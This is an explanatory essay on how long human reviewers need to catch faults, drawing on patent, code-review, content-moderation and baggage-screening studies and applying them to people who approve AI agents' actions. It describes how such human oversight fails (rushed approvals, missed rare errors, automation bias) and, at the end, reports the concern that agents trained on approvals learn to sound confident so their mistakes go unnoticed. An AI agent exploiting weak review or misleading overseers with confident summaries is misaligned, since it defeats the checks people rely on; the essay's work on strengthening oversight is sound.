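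The extra patents alone cannot explain such a large fall in renewals. The study's estimates imply a grant rate of roughly 54% at GS-7 and 73% at GS-14, so about a quarter of the patents granted at the top grade are extra ones. Even if owners had abandoned all of these, the renewal rate would have dropped by only about 26 percentage points. Either lack of time also lowered the quality of patents that examiners would have granted anyway, or something else was affecting renewals. The rise in grants is therefore much stronger evidence than the fall in quality.

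An organisation that oversees agents can use the approval rate as a warning sign without knowing which actions were faulty. If reviewers get less time per action and approve a larger share of actions, while the agent and its tasks stay the same, they are probably approving some they would once have stopped.

### Finding the minimum

Together, these studies suggest that detection rises as people spend longer on a review and eventually flattens, though the evidence for the rise is stronger. Detection must flatten at some point, since nobody can find more than all the faults, but the studies do not show where. The patent figures provide some weak evidence of flattening. The first promotion cuts an examiner's hours by 12% of the original allotment and raises the grant rate by 2.8 percentage points, while the last cuts them by only 4% of the original and raises the rate by 2.9 points. Losing an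 hour seems to matter more when fewer are left, though the change in supervision may account for part of the difference.

A curve that rises from the first second and then flattens does not give a minimum review time. If reviewers have a total time T and spend t on each action they pick at random, they review T / t actions and catch an average of

(T / t) × p × d(t)

where d(t) is the detection rate at depth t. T and p, the share of faulty actions, are fixed, so the best depth is the one with the highest d(t) / t, the detection rate per second spent. On such a curve, that ratio is highest for the shortest possible glance, and reviewers would do best to glance at everything.

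A review has a minimum length because starting takes time. A reviewer has to open the file, remember the task and understand the command before she can notice that anything is wrong. SmartBear, as quoted by Conley, advises spending at least five minutes on a review, "even on a single line of code". At 200 lines an hour, one line would get 18 seconds. For actions of varying size, it therefore makes sense to allow a fixed starting time plus an amount for each line.

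Suppose the shop tests its reviewers and gets the detection rates below. They have six hours a day to review 600 actions, 30 of which are faulty.

| Time per action | Detection rate | Actions reviewed | Faulty actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 20% | 600 | 6.0 |
| 1 minute | 50% | 360 | 9.0 |
| 2 minutes | 80% | 180 | 7.2 |
| 5 minutes | 90% | 72 | 3.2 |

Of these four depths, one-minute reviews catch the most faulty actions. With shorter reviews, a reviewer gets to more actions but misses too much in each, and with longer ones, too many actions go unread. One minute is a sensible minimum for routine actions, but it is too short for deployments because a reviewer would still miss half of the faulty ones. To catch at least 80% of faulty deployments, the shop must spend two minutes on each deployment, even though this lowers the total number of catches.

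Weighing costs, as Paulk suggests, can show whether an even longer review is worthwhile. Going from two minutes to five raises the detection rate by ten percentage points. If one deployment in a hundred is faulty and a faulty one costs the shop $20,000, the extra three minutes save an average of $20 (0.01 × 0.1 × $20,000) and cost $3 at a dollar a minute. For a file edit that is just as likely to be faulty but costs only $20 to fix, the extra time saves an average of two cents.

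An organisation can measure such detection rates by mixing known faulty actions into ordinary ones, giving reviewers different time limits and counting what they flag. It should assign the limits at random, so that neither the hardest actions nor the most careful reviewers end up with the longest times. With 40 faulty actions at each limit, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 20% from 50% but not 50% from 60%. The test should cover each important kind of action separately, because a minute may be plenty of time to review an email but far too little for a database migration.

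An organisation without such a test can still roughly estimate the minimum review time by timing the necessary checks. To approve the shop's deployment properly, a developer has to read the command, look up the unfamiliar option and confirm which database it affects. If a quick, experienced colleague needs 75 seconds for this, anyone who approves the command in ten seconds has probably skipped a check, although someone who takes 75 seconds may have skipped one too.

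### Code written by AI

A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour for three hours a day can read 600 lines. If an agent writes 5,000 lines that day, she reads 12% of them. Suppose the code contains 50 defects, spread evenly. The 600 lines contain six, and if she finds half of them, as the programmers in the study by Kemerer and Paulk roughly did, she catches three and misses 47. Reading everything at that speed would take 25 hours, more than eight such reviewers have in a day. To finish in three hours, she would have to read almost 1,700 lines an hour, well above the speed at which SmartBear doubts that reviewers are looking at the code.

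The figure of 200 comes from code that people wrote, and AI-written code could take more or less time. An agent may produce hundreds of lines of repetitive tests that a reviewer can safely skim, along with three lines on customer permissions that need half an hour, and a line count doesn't reflect that difference. A colleague can explain why she chose an unusual approach, and her reviewers know from experience where she tends to make mistakes. Someone reading an agent's code may have to work out what each part is for from the code alone.

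Naito expects review to be slower when the source of a text is uncertain, because readers then have to infer whether a statement is a measurement, an opinion or a guess. But he notes that nobody has measured the size of this effect, and his calculations allow for no growth in review time per item. He also describes a pressure toward less review, because people check less as models make fewer errors, and they miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

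Research on how developers work with agents in 2025 and 2026 gives some support to that second concern. The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues and the survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* found reviewers taking shortcuts. Neither study measured how many lines people read per hour or what share of defects they found, so neither can replace the figure of 200.

Agents also tend to explain their changes, which could save reviewers time or hide faults. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. SmartBear read a sample of the reviews, saw reviewers argue with the notes and look beyond them, and concluded that writing the notes had led authors to find and fix their own mistakes. Conley thought it more likely that the notes had made reviewers less critical, and wanted to know how often reviewers had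 found defects in the lines that the author had explained.

SmartBear's explanation is less convincing for an agent, because a model can write a confident summary of a change without having checked it again. An organisation can test this by giving all its reviewers the same code with known defects, and giving only half of them the agent's explanation. If the reviewers with the explanation finish sooner and find as many defects, the organisation can shorten the minimum review time. If they finish sooner but find fewer, it should have reviewers read the code before the explanation.

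## Seconds per decision in content moderation

Some social media content moderators have about 19 seconds to decide whether a post, picture or video breaks a platform's rules, while patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on each application. Content moderation is probably the largest case of people checking items that software has sorted for them. According to *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a New York University report (Barrett, 2020), about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram in 2020. On Facebook alone, users and software flagged more than three million items a day.

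### From detection to appeal

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), a report by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, describes how platforms usually handle a new post. Software compares the post with a database of known banned material and blocks it if there is a match. Otherwise the post appears within seconds. A classifier, a program that estimates how likely a post is to break a rule, may then flag it, or a user may report it. Some platforms remove the post automatically if the estimate is high enough, which is common for spam. Other flagged posts wait for a moderator and often stay visible in the meantime. On most platforms, moderators see only posts that software has flagged or users have reported.

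Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, describe how Facebook passes flagged posts to its moderators. Each flag creates a job, which joins a queue of jobs with the same language, region or suspected violation. When a moderator is free, the system gives her the highest-ranked job she is qualified to handle. The ranking can depend on how likely the post is to break a rule, how severe the harm would be and how fast the post is spreading. The moderator can leave the post up, take it down or pass it to a colleague. If she takes it down, its author can usually appeal for another review by the platform.

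Platforms call the time a moderator spends on a decision "handling time". Response time, which runs from the report to the decision, is usually much longer. Most of it is time in the queue, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's guide *Metrics for Content Moderation*. Facebook can calculate handling time as the time a job is on the screen minus inactive periods. Subtracting inactive periods can undercount careful reading, as it can in hospitals.

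Response-time deadlines create pressure to reduce handling time. In one simulation by Makhijani and colleagues, moderators were busy for 96.4% of their hours, and a job took an average of 189 seconds from arrival to decision. Moving one queue to another site added about 3% to the hours of work, which kept moderators busy 99.6% of the time and raised the average to 1,343 seconds, seven times as long. A company in this position can hire more moderators or shorten each review by a few percent, but only hiring is recorded as a cost.

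### Quotas and measured times

Barrett's figure of 600 to 800 items a day comes from one former moderator, Christopher Gray, who began working for a Facebook contractor in Dublin in 2017. Gray said that team leaders set daily targets, with an average handling time of 30 to 60 seconds, and that he would "blast through" 1,000 items when the queue backed up. Facebook said its contractors do not enforce quotas and encourage moderators to take as long as they need.

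Gray's numbers were probably not typical of the whole workforce. If 15,000 moderators worked five days a week and shared three million items a day, each would review 280 items per shift. Some may have handled material that took longer to review, looked at items that a colleague had already reviewed, or spent much of the day on other tasks.

Moderators in India described a faster pace in *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), a study based on interviews with 16 of them. They routinely received about 1,500 items per eight-hour shift, according to *Judgement call* (2025), a University of Queensland news release about the study. That is 19 seconds per item without breaks. They also had to reach 95% accuracy, according to the researchers' article in NRI Affairs, *Hard labour conditions of online moderators*. At 1,500 items, that allows 75 mistakes a shift. Some moderators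 and data labellers in Colombia, Kenya and the Philippines faced financial penalties for missing targets, according to IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation*, which draws on interviews with 113 of them.

These figures are workloads that moderators recalled, whereas Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) timed moderators directly in *Explainability and Hate Speech*. They asked 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 short text posts each. A third of the posts came with no explanation, a third with the rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with a structured explanation that marked the relevant words in the post, such as the group under attack and the insulting comparison. The moderators took an average of 18.14 seconds a post. Structured explanations saved 1.34 seconds, or 7.4%, with no significant change in accuracy. Showing the rule saved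 no time, and most moderators said they looked at it only when in doubt.

This study comes close to testing whether an agent's notes help code reviewers or mislead them. The result is encouraging, but the explanations were more accurate than a model's would have been. They came mostly from human annotations, and the researchers deliberately made 10% of them wrong, while the best published model at the time would have been wrong about half the time. Even so, the study suggests that an approval screen may help a reviewer more by highlighting the option that rebuilds the database than by giving a general warning that deployments can be risky.

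Without explanations, the fastest moderator averaged 6.58 seconds a post and the slowest 45.03, while individual accuracy ranged from 73% to 92%. Calabrese and colleagues did not set different time limits, so the experiment cannot show whether the average of 18 seconds is enough, or how accuracy would change if everyone had ten seconds or thirty. They also measured accuracy against labels from crowdworkers, who may have known less about hate speech than the moderators did.

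### Difficult posts

People take longer over posts that are harder to judge. *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,854 members of the public each saw 15 pairs of invented posts and chose the one in each pair that more clearly broke a hate speech policy. The choice was easy when only one post contained a racist slur. When both contained the same slur, participants had to weigh other details, such as the topic and the replies, and took 31% longer. Davidson made the pairs harder or easier by changing the wording, so this is good evidence that difficulty itself slowed people down. The effect may differ in size for trained moderators, who judge one post at a time.

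A uniform quota takes time away from hard posts because moderators cannot save much on easy ones. Suppose a moderator's 1,500 posts include 1,200 easy ones that take 12 seconds each and 300 hard ones that need 90 seconds each. Reviewing them all properly would take eleven and a half hours. In an eight-hour shift, if she spends 12 seconds on each easy post, she has only 48 seconds for each hard one. Cutting the easy posts to ten seconds each would add only eight seconds per hard post. If her employer instead limits every post to 19 seconds, the easy posts get more time than they need and the hard ones get about a fifth of the time they need.

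Moderators who can choose their work may avoid hard posts. Chatterjee watched moderators through screen sharing and saw them pick items they could assess quickly and leave complex ones waiting. The quota also affected their decisions. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps, while making it less visible (de-ranking) took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. One moderator said they "would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time".

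A better quota would vary with the work, as the US Patent Office's hours vary by technical field. AI models might help set it. Davidson gave the same pairs of posts to six models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and all six wrote more when the two posts contained the same slur. For a single decision, the length of a model's reasoning was only weakly correlated with how long a person took (0.15 to 0.19). When Davidson averaged over pairs with the same combination of offensive language, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. A platform could therefore use the length of a model's reasoning to allot time to categories of posts, but not to individual posts.

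### Measuring quality apart from speed

Platforms check whether fast decisions are also correct by having a second person review a sample of them. TSPA defines the error rate as the share of decisions that the second person judges wrong, and recommends counting posts wrongly removed separately from posts wrongly left up. Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in 2018 that moderators made the wrong decision in more than one in ten cases.

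A moderator can have a low overall error rate without catching any violations. If 4% of the posts in a queue break the rules and she leaves everything up, she is right 96% of the time and meets the 95% target. Someone who approves every action of an agent that rarely makes mistakes would also have a low error rate.

The second reviewer can be wrong too, so platforms also measure how often reviewers agree. Raw agreement is the share of items on which they make the same decision. Some of that agreement would happen even if both decided at random, especially when nearly every item gets the same answer. The kappa statistic corrects for this:

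κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if reviewers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa is for two reviewers, and Fleiss' kappa is for any fixed number. Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 1,000 posts, first from a queue where violations are common and then from one where they are rare:

| | Common violations | Rare violations |
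|---|---|---|
| Both remove | 450 | 10 |
| Only reviewer A removes | 50 | 50 |
| Only reviewer B removes | 50 | 50 |
| Both leave up | 450 | 890 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.11 |

The two reviewers agree on 90% of posts in both queues. In the queue with rare violations, each reviewer removes 6% of posts, so they would agree on 88.7% by chance (0.06² + 0.94²). When reviewer A removes a post in that queue, reviewer B also removes it only one time in six, compared with nine times in ten in the other queue.

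Real data show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets. Few tweets were scams, and raw agreement on whether a tweet was one was above 97%, but kappa averaged only 0.25 across languages. Kappa was 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, merely offensive and neutral. Faulty actions by agents are probably also rare, so 98% agreement between two reviewers is weak evidence that they judge actions reliably, because two people who each flagged 1% of actions at random would agree just as often.

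A low kappa may mean that the reviewers are careless or that the rule is unclear. Computing kappa separately for each question can help show which. Yang, Smart and Theron (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Auditing the Quality of Manual Content Reviews*, did this with synthetic data on three reviewers and 1,528 products. Kappa was 0.65 for one question and 0.09 for another, which suggests that the second question was badly designed. They also call their overall kappa of 0.47 an "agreement rate", although they define that term as the share of products on which all reviewers agree. When a report gives an "agreement rate", it helps to ask which of the two measures it is.

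High agreement does not prove that the decisions are right. Two reviewers who trust an agent's plan would both approve the online shop's faulty deployment. If the second reviewer can see the first one's decision, she may follow it. Yang and colleagues propose testing for this by showing earlier decisions to one group of reviewers and hiding them from another.

Disagreements that arise in ordinary work are less informative than those from a planned second review. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million log entries from 24 Reddit communities, mostly political or controversial ones, where volunteers and bots moderate together. Moderators disputed roughly one case in seven, often because a person restored a comment that a bot had removed. But the study counts a case as undisputed even if only one moderator looked at it. The true rate could be higher if more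 cases had a second reviewer, or lower if moderators mostly rechecked the doubtful ones.

Appeals have a similar weakness. TSPA points out that a low rate of successful appeals can mean that moderators are usually right or that users have given up. Authors also have no reason to appeal when a moderator wrongly leaves their post up. To estimate how many violations nobody flagged, a platform has to review a random sample of all its content, which is expensive when violations are rare.

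### How much Twitter's staff could review

Tonneau and colleagues also estimated how much hate speech moderators at Twitter (now X) could have handled. They used tweets from one day in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought the company. Five months later, only 20% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, and users had probably deleted some of those themselves.

In the simulation, a classifier scores each tweet, and the moderators start with those that look most hateful and have already attracted the most likes, replies and shares. The number of tweets they can review in a day is

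M × r × h / k

where M is the number of moderators, r is the number of tweets each reviews per hour, h is the hours each works per day and k is the number of people who review each tweet. Tonneau and colleagues assumed 100 tweets an hour, eight hours a day and three reviewers per tweet. Every moderator therefore adds 267 tweets to the daily total, and each tweet gets 108 seconds of attention, 36 from each reviewer. For M, they took the number of moderators that the company reported for each language in 2023 and multiplied it by 31%, the share of manual decisions that concerned hate speech.

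With this staff, moderation would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets in the six languages for which the company reported numbers. The effect was substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Moderators would have seen from about 1% of the hateful tweets in Spanish to 25% in German. Preventing engagement is easier than finding every hateful tweet because 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the early engagement.

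The assumed speed has a weak basis. Tonneau and colleagues derived it from Barrett's figure of 600 to 800 items a day, which was Gray's description of his own target. They chose the upper end because tweets are short, but the Snapchat moderators judged short posts about twice as fast. Tonneau and colleagues consider their assumptions cautious and show how the results change under different ones. To prevent 80% of the engagement in all eight languages they studied, Twitter would have needed 21,665 moderators, at a cost of 7.9% of its annual revenue. If one moderator reviewed each tweet, at a rate of 200 tweets an hour, it would have needed 3,611, at a cost of 1.3%.

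The second option gives each tweet 18 seconds of attention instead of 108, yet it works just as well in the simulation, because the simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they see, however little time they have, and remove it before more people engage with it. Perfect detection is unlikely, since even the study's trained annotators agreed only moderately. If lone moderators working at 200 tweets an hour caught 70% of the hateful tweets they saw, they would prevent about 56% of the engagement instead of 80%.

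Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than technical limits. Their results support the narrower claim that Twitter could have paid for far more review. How much hate speech the extra moderators would have removed depends on their detection rate, which the study did not measure. A company can make the same mistake if it calculates how many reviewers its agents need by dividing the number of actions by a target speed, without testing what reviewers catch at that speed.

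### From posts to actions

Many of these methods would also work for agents' actions. An organisation can have a second person check a random sample of actions without seeing the first reviewer's decisions, then report kappa and the number of faulty actions each reviewer flagged.

Review times from content moderation do not carry over to AI agents. A moderator can usually read a whole tweet and judge it from its text in a few seconds, although bullying and sarcasm may require more context. TSPA lists how far back to look in a user's history as a factor in handling time. Whether an agent's action is acceptable often depends on what came before it. Software can automatically block every copy of a banned image, but the shop's deployment command can have very different effects depending on where the agent runs it.

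The harm from a post tends to grow as more people see it, so a moderator who removes it after an hour can still prevent much of the damage. An AI agent, however, may erase refund records in a second. Thousands of readers can report a bad post, but nobody may notice a bad action by an agent until a customer asks for a refund.

Because history matters so much, it may be inefficient to hand out agents' actions one at a time to whoever is free, as Facebook does with posts. Suppose a reviewer needs 90 seconds to understand what an agent has done so far in a session and 20 seconds to judge each action after that. Reviewing ten actions from one session would take her less than five minutes, but reviewing one action from each of ten sessions would take more than 18. If she had only 19 seconds per action, she would have to decide long before she finished reading the history.

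## Testing whether reviewers notice errors

Users of the coding agent Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic gives the figure while explaining why it built a classifier that can replace many of these approvals, and argues that constant prompts lead to approval fatigue. That may be true, but the approval rate could be just as high if users reviewed every prompt carefully and the agent rarely did anything wrong.

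Suppose two developers each review 1,000 actions, 20 of which are faulty. One developer rejects all 20, along with 50 good actions that she was unsure about. The other rejects 70 good actions and approves all 20 faulty ones. Both approve 93% of the actions, and both may have spent ten seconds on each. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, so a higher approval rate doesn't necessarily mean worse review.

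The approval rate depends on two things that it cannot separate:

approval rate = 1 − [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Here p is the share of actions that are faulty, d is the share of faulty actions that the reviewer detects, and f is the share of good actions that the reviewer rejects. If 2% of actions are faulty and the approval rate is 93%, d could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, because f would only have to fall from 7.1% to 5.1% to keep the approval rate the same. When faulty actions are rare, the approval rate depends mostly on how reviewers treat the good ones.

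Changes over time are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, review times that do not grow as the agent's work becomes more complex, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. An organisation can easily track all three from its logs. But a reviewer may also get faster because she has learned where to look, and only measuring d can distinguish her from a reviewer who has stopped looking.

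### Seeded errors

An organisation can measure the detection rate by putting known faulty items, called seeded errors, in the review queue and counting how many the reviewers flag. Airports routinely do this with a method called threat image projection, in which X-ray machines add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The system records whether the screener reports the item and gives her feedback.

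Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%.

Mitchell and colleagues propose the same method for AI agents. They call the planted errors "canaries" and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should take a break, change tasks or retrain. At the online shop, a manager could take the deployment command that erased the refund records, change a few names and put it in the queue as though an agent had just requested it. The software would have to block the command whatever the reviewer answered, then tell her it was a test. The shop should also exclude planted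 actions from its ordinary counts of actions and catches.

Suppose the shop's reviewers catch 28 of 40 seeded errors. Their measured detection rate is 70%, but with only 40 seeds the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson formula, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

[d̂ + z²/2n ± z√(d̂(1 − d̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where d̂ is the measured rate (0.7), n is the number of seeds (40) and z is 1.96. The result is about 55% to 82%. That is precise enough to rule out a detection rate of 40%, but not to distinguish 70% from 80%. To get within about five percentage points either way, the shop would need about 320 seeds. If its reviewers look at 360 actions a day and one in a hundred is a seed, 40 seeds take about eleven working days and 320 take about four months.

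Results for individuals are even less certain. If one of the two reviewers saw half of the seeds and caught 14 of 20, her interval is 48% to 85%. An employer who retrains everyone who scores below 75% on 20 seeds will retrain some good reviewers who were unlucky.

The shop can also use the detection rate to estimate how many faulty actions its reviewers missed. If they flagged 140 real faulty actions during those eleven days, a detection rate of 70% implies that they reviewed about 200 (140 / 0.7) and missed about 60. Across the interval, the number missed ranges from about 30 to about 120. The estimate assumes that real faults are as easy to notice as seeded ones.

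A reviewer who rejects every action will catch every planted error, so the organization has to report the false alarm rate along with the detection rate. To measure false alarms, someone has to check a sample of the rejected actions.

### What spoils the test

Reviewers may recognise a seeded error because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 24% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. At least one of these problems appeared in 34% of the images. Most of the images with problems showed loose items in trays, 65% of which were affected, compared with 8% of those showing bags and suitcases.

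The screeners had just spent an hour learning what flaws in the projected images look like, so they probably notice fewer of them at work. The hit rate was 88%, but the ratings don't show how many of those hits depended on a flaw. But Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners could start looking for flaws in the images instead of weapons in the bags. Screeners may also do far worse on real threats than on projected ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate as high as 95% for baggage screeners, though that figure and the 88% hit rate come from different tests, so the gap between them does not measure how much easier the projected items are.

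Errors planted to test reviewers can look artificial. For example, an AI agent's command might name a server the company does not own, or a dangerous deletion might appear with nothing earlier in the session leading up to it. The safest source of planted errors is the organisation's own record of past incidents, with the surrounding history included. Even these become less effective as reviewers talk to one another.

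Reviewers can also learn what kind of error to expect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 160 students searched a screen of letters for either a T or an O, each present in 10% of the ordinary trials. The researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a target and told the students afterwards where it was. When all the extra targets were Ts, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials but no more of the Os. In another experiment, which tracked eye movements, students looked first at the letters that resembled the more frequent extra target.

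If the shop seeds only dangerous deletions, its reviewers may get better at noticing deletions but still miss emails to the wrong customer. The measured detection rate would rise even though detection of most faults had not changed. The shop should vary the errors it seeds and reserve some kinds for occasional use. The size of the effect may differ from that in experiments with letters on a screen, which are much simpler than commands.

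The experiments also suggest that seeding improves reviewers' detection. In the eye-tracking experiment, students went from finding 68% of ordinary targets to finding 76% once the extra trials began. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to people's sense that targets had become more common, rather than to the feedback. The detection rate measured in a seeded queue may therefore be higher than the rate in the same queue without seeds.

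A test with too many errors overstates detection even more. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. The researchers gave the added cases fictitious names and kept them out of the official records, and no radiologist reported recognising one. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers.

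Nine months later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They missed 12% of the cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, all six found the same seven, and each of the other eight was found by at least one of them. A hospital that had run only the laboratory test would have estimated its detection rate at 88% instead of 70%.

The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, because people should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake. Either way, the shop should add a few seeded errors a week to ordinary work rather than give its reviewers a batch of 40 in a separate session.

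Mitchell and colleagues point out that seeding errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may use the results to judge employees' performance. Reviewers would then have a reason to concentrate on finding the seeded errors.

### Why reviewers miss errors

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated it in laboratory searches in 2005. When they reduced the share of trials containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments found the same effect in searches of baggage images, mammograms and road scenes.

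People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before they report one. This makes a reviewer more likely to miss the one command in a thousand that deletes customers' records, though the same habits are sensible in most of life, where an apparent sighting of something rare is usually a mistake.

Whether people notice a target also depends on how often that kind of target appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for banned items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, even if an agent makes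 many small mistakes, its reviewers may miss a rare catastrophic one.

Making people take longer does not seem to fix the problem. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and that these also increased false alarms. If a company disables the "approve" button for ten seconds, it will record longer review times but may catch few additional errors. However, the targets in these experiments were visible on the screen. A reviewer who has to look up what a command does needs time to do so, even if she is alert.

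Attention also declines during long, monotonous work, which psychologists study as a loss of vigilance. In older vigilance experiments, people watched for brief signals and missed a larger share of them when they were rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that medical screening differs because the image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Watching an agent's log scroll past is more like the vigilance experiments, since a developer may miss a line if she looks away for a second. Answering approval requests is more like reading medical images, because each request stays on the screen until she responds.

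Reviewers can miss errors because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 members of the public who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rare ones. If the same is true of reviewers, shorter sessions might help more than spending longer on each action. Nobody has established how long a person can review agents' actions before they start missing more errors, but the limits suggested for code review, between one and two hours at a time, are a reasonable starting point.

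Even an alert reviewer may defer to the agent because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, so Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers record their own view first. This is practical when a reviewer is choosing between two designs, but less so when they are reviewing eighteen commands in a few minutes.

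Dhanorkar and colleagues found signs of automation bias when the developers they interviewed worked on something unfamiliar. One, faced with technical details of a library they had never used, said, "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had delivered a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." That review covered every line and may have taken hours, but someone who barely knows a language is likely to miss its subtler errors.

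Other developers in the study relied on a quick look at function names or the agent's summary of its changes. One gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when their answers agreed. Agreement is useful if the agents make different mistakes, but two agents that share a model or a misleading instruction may agree on a wrong answer.

### A seeded test with a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment to measure how often people catch a coding agent's errors. Each of the 36 participants used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it contained an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it contained a silent defect, which broke one requirement but did not make the tests fail. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered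 only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. After 34 of the 43 tasks in which they missed the defect (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. An organisation therefore learns little by asking its reviewers whether they are sure.

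Most participants did check the code. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily expose the mistake, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance was not zero. The researchers traced how far people got with each silent defect:

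| What participants did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Made at least one check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that result | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted check. The detection rate was about 45% if it includes the four defects that participants recognised but failed to fix. The most common failure was a check that was too general, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five tasks, the evidence was on the screen but the participant did not see what it meant.

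People who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. The longer average includes time spent repairing the code, so the gap is not clear evidence that time measures scrutiny, and it does not show that five extra minutes would have helped the people who missed the defect.

How people used the time is more revealing. They spent 62% of it not typing in tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. A timer that stops after a short period of inactivity would discard much of this time and could make the better reviewers look less attentive. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

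Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three solutions performed. In the second round they were no more likely to make an extra check, but their checks were more often relevant and they interpreted the results better. Seeded errors with feedback might therefore train reviewers as well as test them. However, one participant said that the first results "made me think there might be a trap", and such suspicion may not last in ordinary work.

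A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests. When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the rapid decline as tentative.

The overall success rate of 39% is not a reliable general estimate for people who oversee agents. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. At least one participant made less effort because the tasks had no real consequences. On the other hand, the agent's code was wrong in two-thirds of the tasks. Where errors are much rarer, the low-prevalence effect would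 make people miss more of them.

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued that such problems will get worse with use, because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train future agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents will learn to sound confident, and their mistakes will become harder to notice.

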